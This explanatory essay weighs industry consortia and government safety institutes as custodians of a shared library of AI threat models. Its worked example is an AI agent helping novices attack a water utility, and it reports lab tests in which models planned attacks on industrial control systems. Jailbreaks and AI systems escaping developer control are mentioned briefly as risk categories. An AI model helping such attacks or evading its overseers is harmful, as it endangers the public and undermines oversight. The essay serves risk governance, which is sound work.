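# Who should write and maintain a shared library of AI threat models

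## What a shared threat-model library is and what its custodian does

In AI safety, a threat model is a structured account of how an AI system could lead to a specified harm. It describes who or what causes the harm, the steps involved, how the AI helps, and how severe the harm could be. Companies that build the most capable AI models use threat models to decide which dangerous abilities to test for before a release. For instance, a company worried about biological weapons has to decide whether it is concerned about a lone student or a state laboratory. Only the student needs basic instruction, so the company learns little about one from a test designed for the other.

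Most developers write their own threat models. A threat-model library would replace some of that work with a maintained collection that several developers and outside evaluators use as the basis for their tests. Each threat model in the library is an entry, and the body responsible for the entries is the custodian. The custodian could be an industry consortium such as the Frontier Model Forum, a government safety institute, a standards body or an independent nonprofit. It will influence which dangers the developers under test (the assessed firms) have to look for.

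### What an entry contains

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) divides risk modeling into scenario building, which lays out the causal steps from a source of danger to a harm, and risk estimation, which assigns the scenario a likelihood and a severity. It uses "threat modeling" only for scenarios in which an adversary intends harm. A shared library needs a broader definition, because several developers also test for AI systems escaping their makers' control, which can happen without anyone intending it.

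The example entry below describes an invented criminal group with few technical skills that uses an AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step computer tasks with little supervision) to disrupt a regional water utility. The entry leaves out anything an attacker could use. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) proposes six attributes that a drafter could use to describe the group: technical sophistication with AI, prior knowledge of the field, organization, infrastructure, money and time. The invented group is weaker than the one in Zhang's sample profile, a five-person criminal group that can build software around AI models.

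| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Actor | Five people under informal leadership who want a ransom. They use AI through ready-made interfaces, understand hacking in outline, own ordinary computers, can spend less than $50,000 and want a result within a month. |
| Step 1: choose a utility | AI adds little. Public information is enough. |
| Step 2: enter its office network | AI adds something, but criminals can already buy stolen passwords. |
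| Step 3: cross into the network that runs the pumps | AI adds a great deal. The group could hardly find a route alone. |
| Step 4: understand the equipment | AI adds a great deal. The group has never worked with such machines. |
| Step 5: interrupt service and demand payment | AI adds something. |
| Harm | Several days of unreliable water for a region, with repair costs and lost business. |
| Evidence | Laboratory tests and real attacks on utilities, August to October 2026. |
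| Assumptions | The group can obtain a capable agent, get past its safeguards and direct it competently. The utility's defenses are typical for its size. |
| Version | 1.0, November 2026 |

The evidence for steps 3 and 4 is recent. *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) describes a test in which the security firm Frenos gave ten AI models information about industrial targets and asked them to piece together attack plans. Three of the ten succeeded in roughly 90% of attempts. The strongest foreign open-weight model, meaning one that anybody can download and run, succeeded in 36.2%, and the strongest American open-weight model in 5.2%. Frenos used a fairly simple setup, and its co-founder thinks a better one could have raised the scores. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports on a separate trial in the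 consulting firm Booz Allen's isolated laboratory, where AI models met every objective across eight scenarios. They got from a breach at the network's edge to the industrial control network in just over 16 minutes.

There are real attacks too. In August 2026, American security agencies warned that unidentified hackers were aiming AI-generated scripts at a common type of industrial controller (Greig, 2026, *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools*). *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the attackers changed the water pressure in some towns and officials told residents to boil their water, but the disruption stayed limited. *The Telegraph* attributed a shutdown at a British power plant to hackers backed by Iran, and one specialist had medium confidence that the same attacker was behind the American incidents.

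None of this evidence shows five beginners doing it. The laboratory results are about models, and the suspects in real cases are experienced and probably backed by a state. So the entry depends on its assumption that unskilled people can direct a capable agent, and a good entry would make that explicit.

The assumption also shows how quickly an entry can become outdated. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, December 2025) presents nine detailed models of AI-assisted cyberattacks. Eight of the twenty authors were at the nonprofit SaferAI. The team excluded scenarios it judged unrealistic, such as hobby hackers attacking critical infrastructure. Both of its infrastructure scenarios have attackers at level four on a five-level scale that runs from amateurs to the most capable states. The team would probably have excluded the utility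 entry too. Less than a year later, the judgment that such attacks are unrealistic looks doubtful, though nobody has refuted it.

### From an entry to a test

Analysts can start from a catastrophe and ask how AI might help bring it about, or start from a model's abilities and ask how someone might misuse them. Good threat modeling does both, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). Either way, analysts should identify specific tasks, the model capabilities those tasks require, and the other tools the attacker would use. Testers then measure those capabilities.

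Which step deserves a test? The arithmetic in Murray and colleagues' models gives a useful answer. They estimate expected harm as a product of four factors:

expected yearly harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

An attempt succeeds only if every step succeeds, so the third factor is itself the product of the chances at each step. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the criminal group without AI has chances of 1, 0.3, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.5 at the five steps. Its overall chance is then 0.00075, or about one success in 1,300 attempts. An AI agent that tripled the group's chance of entering the office network, from 0.3 to 0.9, would only triple the overall chance. An agent that raised steps 3 and 4 to 0.5 each would multiply it by fifty, to about one success in 27. AI can raise the overall chance most at the steps where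 the attacker is least likely to succeed, so a tester with a limited budget should begin with steps 3 and 4.

For step 3, the tester could build a mock utility network, give the agent the foothold that the group would have after step 2, and count how often the agent reaches the control network. That measures what the agent can do alone. Measuring uplift, the extra ability a person gains from an AI system, requires a trial in which one group of volunteers works with the AI and another works without it. Zhang describes a trial from March 2026 in which novices with access to AI models answered biosecurity questions about four times as accurately as novices with only internet search. A trial for the utility entry would recruit people with little hacking experience and give them about a month.

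The actor field thus determines who takes part in the test, how long they get, how much computing they may buy, and how many tries count as one attack. The developer then sets a capability threshold, a level of performance at which it must add safeguards before release. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by the nonprofit AI evaluator METR, treats threat models as the context developers need to set such thresholds.

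The numbers are less reliable than the structure. Murray and colleagues asked nine cybersecurity experts to estimate the factors for one scenario, and the experts disagreed most about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage. The team treats each step as a plain success or failure, although real attacks are not that simple, and advises against basing decisions on its exact figures for now. It argues for publishing them anyway because experts can then see exactly where they disagree. That is a fair argument for having entries at all, since two people who both call a risk "severe" may otherwise never discover that they have different attackers in mind.

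### How developers do it now

By December 2025, twelve companies had published frontier safety policies, which describe how they test for and respond to severe risks. METR's comparison shows that some of these policies cover more risks than others. Google DeepMind's has threat models for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research and misaligned AI. Meta's covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological risks. An internal group at OpenAI reviews and approves the company's threat models.

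Two policies that name the same danger may describe different attackers. When Zhang surveyed the policies in April 2026, Amazon's described a cyberattacker with moderate skill and undergraduate-level knowledge. Magic's described a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing, while Google DeepMind's mentioned well-resourced states. The policies of Anthropic, Cohere, Naver and Nvidia described no cyberattacker. If Amazon and Magic both announced that their models gave attackers no meaningful help, a reader could not tell whether they had measured the same thing.

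Zhang considers the objection that a common scheme would force one view of the threat on organizations that disagree. Zhang replies that a shared vocabulary for attackers doesn't require agreement about threats and only makes disagreements visible. That reply works for Zhang's proposal, which standardizes only the description of the attacker. The objection is stronger against a library, which also standardizes the scenarios, because a danger missing from a shared library could be missing from everybody's tests at once.

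SaferAI has published the most detailed grading of current practice. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2026) scores the twelve policies against 65 weighted criteria derived from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover four equally weighted dimensions: identifying risks, analyzing them, treating them and governing the process. One researcher initially scored the first three dimensions, another scored governance, and two more reviewed the results. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

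Risk modeling makes up a tenth of the total score. To score well, a company had to publish risk models for all the dangers it identified (with hazardous details removed), define its method, and have outsiders validate the models. Meta got 41%, xAI 31% and Anthropic 29%. The other nine scored from 4% (Magic and Naver) to 18% (OpenAI). Meta did best because it published concrete scenarios and linked each one to the abilities an AI would need. The scorers considered xAI's five-step account of biological and chemical weapon design the leading example in the industry. No company published probability or severity scores for its risk models.

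These grades measure what companies commit to on paper. As Stelling and colleagues acknowledge, a firm with careful private threat models but a thin public document would score badly. They also set a deliberately high bar, and SaferAI helped write one of the twelve policies, that of the Emirati company G42. Some of the scored texts are out of date, including those of Anthropic and Meta, which issued new versions in 2026. Still, outsiders can only compare what companies publish, and the published policies offer little material for a shared library.

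The law pushes each developer to do this work on its own. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act, according to its chairs' statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Companies that sign its safety chapter commit to creating, applying and updating a safety and security framework. They must define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that their model has not reached, and Touzet and colleagues note that the Code explicitly calls on them to model systemic risks. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that includes how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $1 million for each violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, will require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to "New York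 RAISE Act" (The Paypers, November 2026). None of these provisions mentions a common library or a custodian, but they don't stop several developers from working from the same entries.

### The custodian's duties

Looking after a library involves seven jobs, and one body need not do them all.

1. Proposing. Somebody has to notice that an entry is missing. For the utility case that might be a developer, a water company or a security firm that has just cleaned up after an attack. A custodian that waits for developers to propose entries may wait a long time, since Stelling and colleagues found no developer with a committed process for discovering new kinds of risk.
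2. Drafting. The utility entry needs people who know AI agents and people who know pumps, and few people know both.
3. Checking. Reviewers who did not write the entry go through its evidence and assumptions. They would ask, for example, why anyone should believe that beginners can direct the agent.
4. Approving. A named person or committee decides that the entry belongs in the library, and so that the assessed firms should test against it.
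5. Controlling access. The custodian may keep versions of one entry at different levels of detail. The public could see the table above, while testers would get the design of the mock network.
6. Revising. New evidence may change an entry's assumptions or make the entry obsolete, and users need to know which version a test relied on.
7. Hearing objections. A developer may complain that the attacker is a fantasy, or a utility that the harm is too low. Each should get an answer with reasons.

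Within a single developer, colleagues do most of these jobs. Touzet and colleagues sketch a different split, in which regulators require the modeling, developers do it, independent experts audit it, and regulators compare the results with risk limits set in advance. They offer this as one coherent option and leave the choice to policymakers. This split covers checking and approving reasonably well, but it leaves open who would maintain a common set of scenarios, because each developer would still write its own.

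### Four tests for a custodian

Any candidate for these jobs has to do well on four criteria. Independence means the assessed firms cannot steer what the library contains. Access to sensitive information means the custodian can see what a sound entry depends on, such as test results for unreleased models, incident reports from utilities, and intelligence about who is planning what. Speed means a short update lag, which is the time between a change in what AI systems can do and when that change appears in the library. Legitimacy means the people affected by the entries, including those who had no part in writing them, accept the custodian's right to decide.

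The utility entry shows how these conflict. Its weakest point is the assumption about beginners, and some of the best evidence on that would be in the assessed firms' own records of how people use their agents. A custodian that depends on the firms' goodwill to see those records has a reason to assess them leniently. A custodian that stays independent of them may have to rely on news reports, and Frenos did not even disclose which models it had tested.

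A custodian that adds entries quickly has less time for the consultation that would make them legitimate. The warning about AI-generated scripts came in August 2026 and the laboratory results followed in October. A custodian that wanted the entry in use by November would have had a few weeks to draft and approve it. Properly consulting water companies, small developers and foreign governments would take longer. Without that consultation, a small developer that suddenly had to pay for a month-long uplift trial could fairly question the legitimacy of the decision.

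Secrecy creates a further conflict. Suppose an intelligence agency knows of a criminal group that has already tried steps 3 and 4 with an AI agent. A custodian with access to that information could write a much better entry, but it could not show the public why the entry had changed. Readers would have to take the new version on trust, and how much they trusted it would depend on who the custodian was.

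## Judging an industry consortium as custodian

The Frontier Model Forum is the nearest thing to an industry custodian. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. It doesn't run a shared threat-model library, but it gets rival developers to discuss threat models and passes sensitive findings between them. Its record is therefore the best evidence of how a consortium would do the job.

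### Who belongs, who pays and who decides

In 2024 the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page listed three conditions for joining. A company had to show that it could develop or deploy frontier models at scale. It needed a safety record, including public guidelines and a review process that could delay or suspend a deployment. It also had to support the Forum financially for at least three years. The Forum defines a frontier model fairly broadly, as one that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least a year.

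With six member companies, the Forum is still small. Just Security's August 2026 analysis, *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, notes that the members include neither SpaceXAI nor any startup. SpaceXAI is the successor to xAI, so the Forum would draft its biological entries without the company whose account of weapon design Stelling and colleagues considered the best in the industry.

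Members' fees pay for the Frontier Model Forum. Its operating revenue was $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025, according to its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025). It also manages the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million research fund that the Forum's four founders and several philanthropies support.

The Frontier Model Forum is a 501(c)(6), the American tax category for trade associations, though its *Our mission* page states that it does no lobbying. Executive director Chris Meserole runs it under a board of company representatives. Most of the six board members in the annual report work on policy or public affairs, including Anthropic's head of global affairs and OpenAI's head of national security policy. According to the launch text, *Our purpose*, the founders also promised an advisory board of people from diverse backgrounds, but neither the annual report nor the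 mission page mentions one.

### What the members tell each other

In March 2025 all the members signed a voluntary agreement to share information about the most serious AI risks. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three categories:

- Vulnerabilities are flaws in a model's defenses, such as jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to ignore its safeguards.
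- Threats are attempts to break into or tamper with the models themselves, including who might be behind them.
- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, for example in weapons development or cyberattacks.

"Threats" here means threats to AI models, whereas a library entry usually describes a threat to people or other systems. A library would draw mostly on the third category. If one member found that its agent could reach a water utility's pumps from the office network, it could warn the other five members but would not have to.

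Only member firms receive the information shared through the Frontier Model Forum. The Forum's May 2026 brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, lists nine permitted uses for it, including designing evaluations, profiling attackers and improving safeguards. None clearly covers publishing a threat model for outsiders, although the safety research use mentions independent evaluations. A custodian would probably need the members to change the terms before it could use their evidence in public entries.

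According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026, members have used the agreement to share security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, and this has helped them make their models safer. The Forum has also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data on "dual-use prompts", meaning requests that could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose. The *Progress Update* gives no count of the items shared and no example of a safeguard that changed as a result. The May brief mentions "concrete safety and security improvements" without naming one. The companies have probably shared something useful, but an outsider can't tell how much, or whether one member supplied most of it.

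### Biological threat models, so far

The Frontier Model Forum comes closest to acting as a custodian in biology. Its *AI-Bio Workstream* page lists "shared understandings" of threat models among the group's aims, and the annual report describes bi-monthly meetings on the subject with experts from inside and outside the companies.

One product of those meetings was the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (May 2025). The Forum compared its members' safety policies and found that they set roughly the same threshold. Under it, a model needs further assessment or stronger safeguards once it helps people with limited scientific expertise obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat significantly more than other available resources do. This is progress because six companies now share a description of the attacker and an idea of what counts as uplift.

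The developers agree less on the details, which the Forum prints in an appendix. In Anthropic's threat model, attackers have a basic science or engineering background, money and up to a year. Anthropic compares its AI model with the online resources of 2023, OpenAI uses the tools of 2021, and Amazon uses whatever else is publicly available. As public tools improve, the same new model will look less dangerous by Amazon's measure than by OpenAI's. The Forum calls the choice of baseline an open question and acknowledges that nobody has defined "significant", so each developer decides for itself how much help from a model counts as significant.

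The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (July 2026) covers AI agents that operate specialized biological software. Such agents could let less skilled people use advanced tools and let skilled people build worse weapons than before. The Forum lists four ways the first could happen and three ways the second could, but it never follows one attacker from a starting point to a harm.

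| Part of an entry | Biosafety thresholds, May 2025 | Agents and biological tools, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | People with limited expertise. Details differ by company. | Non-experts, experts, and AI systems with little human oversight, all in general terms. |
| Steps | Five abilities to test for, without a scenario that connects them. | Seven ways in which AI could help, in no sequence. |
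| Harm | No shared estimate of likelihood or severity. | No estimate of likelihood or severity. |
| Evidence | Kinds of test that could supply it. | Published studies, in footnotes. |
| Assumptions | Some, such as the need for laboratory access. No agreed baseline. | Some, such as the spread of automated laboratories. |
| Version | A date. | A date. |

A tester with both briefs would know which broad abilities matter but couldn't work out whom to recruit for an uplift trial, how long to give participants, or what to let the comparison group use.

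The Forum may keep fuller threat models private. It says it publishes on this subject only after careful expert review, because a detailed scenario could help an attacker. One project that the AI Safety Fund supported sounds closer to a library. The firm Nemesys Insights wrote about 1,000 test prompts on bacterial threats and matched them to the sequence of steps leading to an attack, so that developers could see where a model helps an attacker most. In December 2025 the prompts were still awaiting a review of whether publishing them would be dangerous.

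### Three years of output

In September 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page listed 18 issue briefs, five technical reports and one research update. The Forum published one in 2023, seven in 2024, eight in 2025 and eight in the first seven months of 2026. This is a respectable output for a body with $3 million a year.

The timing of the briefs is less encouraging. A custodian has to maintain old documents as well as write new ones, and the Forum has done more writing than maintaining. Four of the five briefs devoted to biology appeared between December 2024 and July 2025, and the fifth came a year later. The list has no new edition of the thresholds brief, although Anthropic and Meta have since revised the policies it describes.

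The Forum has also not built a library it planned earlier. The 2023 launch announcement, *Microsoft, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI launch Frontier Model Forum*, promised a strong initial focus on "a public library of technical evaluations and benchmarks", but the publications page includes no such library. The AI Safety Fund has paid for usable individual tests, but nobody has assembled them into a collection. One of them is the Virology Capabilities Test, whose 322 questions are available to safety teams, regulators and academic researchers.

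### Why developers might do it well

The consortium's members know their own models better than anyone else. They can test a model months before the public sees it, and they have records of how people misuse released models. A developer could check the utility entry's assumption about beginners against its own logs, while an outside custodian would have to ask for the logs or run an expensive trial.

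Member companies can also warn each other early. Even before the agreement, the Forum arranged for researchers at other companies to hear about jailbreaks Anthropic had found and OpenAI's reports on malicious users. A custodian with that channel could start revising an entry before an attack became public.

A custodian also needs companies' trust. In its May 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum argues that sharing quickly loses its value if companies fear that it will expose them to penalties, lawsuits or a competitive disadvantage. It warns against arrangements in which sharing a finding triggers a duty to report it to a regulator. I expect a company that caught its agent coaching a beginner through a break-in to be more candid with five firms in the same position than with a body that could fine it.

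That trust has limits because the members are competitors, and Just Security notes that commercial pressure and personal rivalries may also restrict their cooperation.

### Why outsiders might object

An industry consortium would let the companies being tested choose what to test for. If the utility entry called for a month-long trial with beginners, all six members would have to pay for it, and a bad result could delay a launch. They would all have a reason to judge the scenario unrealistic, and they could do so in good faith.

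Outsiders might never learn that the scenario had been considered. In a small example of this problem, the Forum left several of Meta's threat scenarios out of the comparison in its thresholds brief and mentioned this in a footnote. The omission did little damage because Meta's policy was public and anyone could look up the missing scenarios. Outsiders couldn't do that if the library were confidential.

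The Forum has answers to some of these concerns. It says it kept its agreement narrow deliberately, because well-defined categories bring together the people who can fix a problem and spare them irrelevant material. It calls sharing among members a first step, and plans to include other frontier companies and explore exchanges with governments. It also consults outside scientists in its workstreams.

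The defense of narrow scope works well for jailbreaks, where a flood of vague reports would waste everyone's time, but less well for a library, where a missing entry can mean that no developer tests for that threat. The danger of publishing details also doesn't justify complete silence about which scenarios the members rejected. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* already proposes sorting test information into what the public may see, what trusted experts may see and what stays private. The Forum could sort information about rejected scenarios the same way and let outside experts read the reasons for rejection.

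### How far competition law lets rivals go

American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. Courts treat some, such as certain agreements to limit output, as illegal whatever their purpose. For others, courts weigh the harm to competition against the benefits, and Just Security argues that public safety counts for little in that weighing.

Rivals can write a common description of an attacker without limiting output, but the library's entries inform capability thresholds, and a threshold can delay a release. If six rivals agreed to delay any model that scored above a certain point on the utility test, a court might see an agreement to restrict supply.

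Company lawyers are already cautious. Meserole told a House subcommittee in June 2026 that members had taken "a fairly conservative approach" to even discussing how to identify distillation (training a model on another model's answers). They had not discussed how to counter it. Distillation costs the members money, so joint action against it may look more suspicious than joint work on a water-utility scenario. Still, a custodian that needs a lawyer's approval for each conversation will revise its entries slowly. In late 2024, federal agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, and getting their opinion on a specific plan often takes months.

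A U.S. Senate bill that Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced in July 2026, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), would remove some of the doubt. It would let companies exchange information to identify, test or reduce six kinds of AI risk, including help with biological and cyber weapons, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and loss of human oversight. The utility entry would qualify, but an entry on harmful manipulation, which Google DeepMind's policy covers, probably would not unless it also involved one of the six risks.

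To qualify for the protection, a company would have to prove that it acted in good faith and almost entirely for safety, and would need internal controls to limit other uses of what it learned. The exemption for sharing information would not permit price-fixing or boycotts. Companies that wanted to delay a model together would first have to notify the Justice Department. Just Security supports the bill, but its contributors also advised the bill's sponsors.

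Others doubt that the companies need a new law. The lawyer Miller writes in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Hanley and Rao, in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026), call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson has questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for safety rules and antitrust exemptions at the same time (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). A September lawsuit accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI of illegally agreeing to slow AI development (AP, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026).

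Most of this dispute is about coordinated slowdowns, which a library doesn't require. A consortium could lower its legal risk by agreeing on scenarios and tests while leaving each member to decide alone what to do about the results. That would make the library somewhat less effective, since two companies could get the same bad result and only one might hold back its model.

Three of the Forum's members may soon put their effort elsewhere. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly plan a separate body, without government oversight, to set standards for testing models before release (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*).

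### The gene-synthesis precedent

Companies that make DNA to order have faced a similar problem. In 2006 a reporter from *The Guardian* ordered a segment of smallpox DNA and had it delivered to a London apartment, as EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022) recounts. Any supplier could check its orders more carefully, but a customer it turned away could try another supplier.

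In November 2009 five suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed on a common protocol for screening customers and the sequences they ordered. The five estimated that they had about 80% of the world's gene-synthesis capacity (Bionity, *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*, 2009). So competitors can agree on a shared safety procedure, and a handful of large ones can cover most of a market. The five suppliers also went further than the Forum has, because they promised to apply the protocol rather than only publish advice.

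The remaining 20% or so of capacity lay outside the agreement. The consortium had grown to 23 members by 2022, but membership stayed voluntary. A supplier had to demonstrate its screening to join, but EBRC found that nobody required a retest afterwards, so a company could let its screening decline and remain a member.

The consortium was also slow to revise the protocol. Its 2017 update came eight years after the original, and the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (2018) presented it as a way to meet US health department guidance and other international standards. An AI library updated only every eight years would be useless, as the utility entry illustrates.

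Even with a common protocol, it was hard to tell whether members' screening worked equally well. A consortium working group later set out to build a shared set of test sequences. *Progress And Prospects For a Nucleic Acid Screening Test Set* explains that this is difficult because biological risks are broad and definitions of what counts as a risk are ambiguous. The Forum has the same trouble defining "significant" uplift.

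Governments eventually added some outside pressure to screen. A 2024 US framework required life-science organizations with federal funding to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that complied with it, according to Eurofins Genomics' *US Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Compliance*. That gave suppliers outside the consortium a commercial reason to screen, but privately funded buyers could still use suppliers that didn't comply. In June 2026, the signatories of an open letter were still calling for mandatory screening.

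A government could try the same method with AI by buying models only from developers that test them against the library. This would cover SpaceXAI and the startups without making them join the Forum. It would also require them to follow entries that their largest competitors had written, so the government would need a way to check those entries for itself.

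## Judging a government safety institute as custodian

A government could write the library's entries itself instead of checking entries that companies wrote. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), set up in 2023, could plausibly do this. So could its American counterpart, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a small center within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency. Both test advanced models for dangerous abilities, so they already have to decide which attackers and harms to worry about.

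### Two institutes of very different size

According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published before the American center's latest name change, neither institute has regulatory powers, and no developer has to act on the American one's findings. Their budgets differ far more. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts CAISSI's allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's budget. Transformer counts $15 million for 2026, because it includes half of a two-year government loan, and gives AISI almost six times as much. These figures imply that AISI has between $80 million and $90 million a year. Even CAISSI's budget is more than three times the Frontier Model Forum's revenue.

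| | AISI (UK) | CAISSI (US) |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Measure what the most advanced models can do and how people could misuse them | Act as industry's contact point, lead unclassified evaluations, help write voluntary standards |
| Power over developers | None | None |
| Access to unreleased models | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Yearly budget | About $80–90 million | $10–15 million |
| Staff | More than three times CAISSI's | Few, but technically strong |
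| Head | A director, Henry de Zoete | An acting director since July 2026, who also runs NIST |
| Recent published work | Research on safeguards and biological tools, plus open-source testing code | Assessments of Chinese models, plus draft guidance on evaluation |

An institute's budget matters because someone has to pay for the tests behind an entry. A month-long uplift trial with beginners, like the one the utility entry calls for, would take a noticeable share of CAISSI's budget and a small share of AISI's.

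AISI's research is also closer to what a library needs. In October 2026 UK AISI published a test of whether leading coding agents can re-create biological AI tools from limited information about them. Many biological threat models assume that an attacker can't get a restricted tool. If an agent can rebuild the tool from a published paper, that assumption is wrong and the library entries that rely on it need a new version. In a second study published the same day, AISI found that removing dangerous material from the training data of open-weight protein models works, but that further training may undo it.

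Developers also seem to find AISI more useful than the American center. Transformer compared the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and found several vulnerabilities credited to AISI and none to the center. This is only suggestive, since companies choose what to publish and the center may have reported its findings privately.

### What CAISSI's mandate allows

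NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page lists the center's duties. The center is to be "industry's primary point of contact within the U.S. government" for testing and joint research on commercial AI, which the Trump administration calls "super intelligence" or SI. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of AI abilities that may threaten national security. It should focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons."

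The utility entry fits this mandate well. An entry on an AI system escaping its developer's control fits less well, because its fit depends on what counts as "demonstrable". A library is most useful when it describes a danger before anyone has demonstrated it. A custodian that waited for a demonstration would often be late, as Murray and colleagues may have been with amateur attacks on infrastructure.

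CAISSI is also limited to unclassified work. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 assigned classified testing of AI models' hacking abilities to other agencies, so CAISSI might draft the utility entry without seeing some of the government's best evidence.

Two further duties would make CAISI a problematic custodian of an international library. It has to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and help ensure American dominance of international standards. If it removed an expensive test from an entry, a foreign regulator could reasonably ask whether the test was useless or merely inconvenient to American companies.

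### Guidance on how to test

CAISSI's most relevant document is the draft *Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, or SP 2400-801. NIST opened it for comment from November 24 until February 22, 2027, in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). In NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, CAISSI offered an earlier draft, on automated benchmarks, for voluntary use.

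SP 2400-801 is guidance on how to evaluate uplift, not a set of threat models. The two are easy to confuse because every uplift trial requires deciding which attackers the volunteers represent. Guidance on method can help each tester make that choice sensibly and report it, while an entry in a threat model library sets the attacker once for all testers.

So two developers could follow good guidance on uplift and still test for different attackers, as Amazon and Magic would if they kept their present policies. The guidance would make each developer's results more trustworthy, but the two sets of results would not be comparable.

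NIST has some experience keeping a shared catalog. NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026) announced a draft taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, sorted by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge, with an index so that other documents can refer to a specific attack. The taxonomy covers attacks on AI models, whereas most library entries would cover attacks that people carry out using AI models. But its format is close to what a library needs, and NIST drafted the taxonomy from a literature review, conversations with experts and its own research, without any single company in charge.

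NIST's consultation timetable is slower than is ideal for a library. NIST allowed 39 days for comments on the taxonomy and 90 days for SP 2400-801. If a 90-day consultation on the utility entry began in November, it would end in late February, with revisions still to follow. A custodian could issue a provisional entry sooner and consult afterwards, but developers might then spend money on a test that the final version drops.

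UK AISI has taken a lighter approach. In October 2026 it published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, which gives its view of the challenges that frontier developers are starting to face. The paper is meant to help form best practice, and AISI has no means of imposing requirements. AISI also publishes a playbook for anyone who wants to build an evaluation program, with links to its code. It says other organizations can adopt parts of the playbook or use the whole as a model for their own. This is a sensible way to spread methods, but with a threat model library it would let developers leave out any entry they dislike.

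### The September 2026 access dispute

AISI sees unreleased models because developers choose to show them. In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until American officials had tested them, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). *Politico* reported the request on September 24 and said it came from the Office of the National Cyber Director.

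There is good evidence that the request was made. A senior administration official, whom *Politico* did not name, defended it, saying "they're American companies" and that the government wanted to secure American systems first. The next day a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg.

It is less clear how the companies responded to the request. Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI, and had announced the model only for a set of American organizations. OpenAI declined to comment. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, connects the request to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the two companies launched on September 22. If so, AISI lost the chance to test those models before release, but could presumably still examine them afterwards like any other customer. It could not do this with Mythos 5.1, which was not on sale in Britain.

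The administration soon changed its mind. On October 11 *The Telegraph* reported that American developers could again give AISI early access, and *The Straits Times* carried the story the next day in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

The interruption was short, and there is a reasonable case for letting a government secure its own networks before a dangerous model is shared abroad. But the dispute exposed a weakness that AISI's money can't fix, which is that a British custodian needs the consent of American companies, and they may need their government's consent. If either refuses when a new model makes step 3 of the utility attack easy, AISI would have to revise the entry from published reports or wait.

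CAISSI is in a better position because the companies are American and its government can put pressure on them, though that pressure has come from outside CAISSI. Earlier in 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Transformer reports that CAISSI seems to have tested the model days before Anthropic took it offline, and that its findings had little influence on the decision. In August senators asked the administration to explain the public process and standards behind such limits (*Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026). A published threat model would have answered part of that question by showing which harm the government feared and how the AI model could contribute to it.

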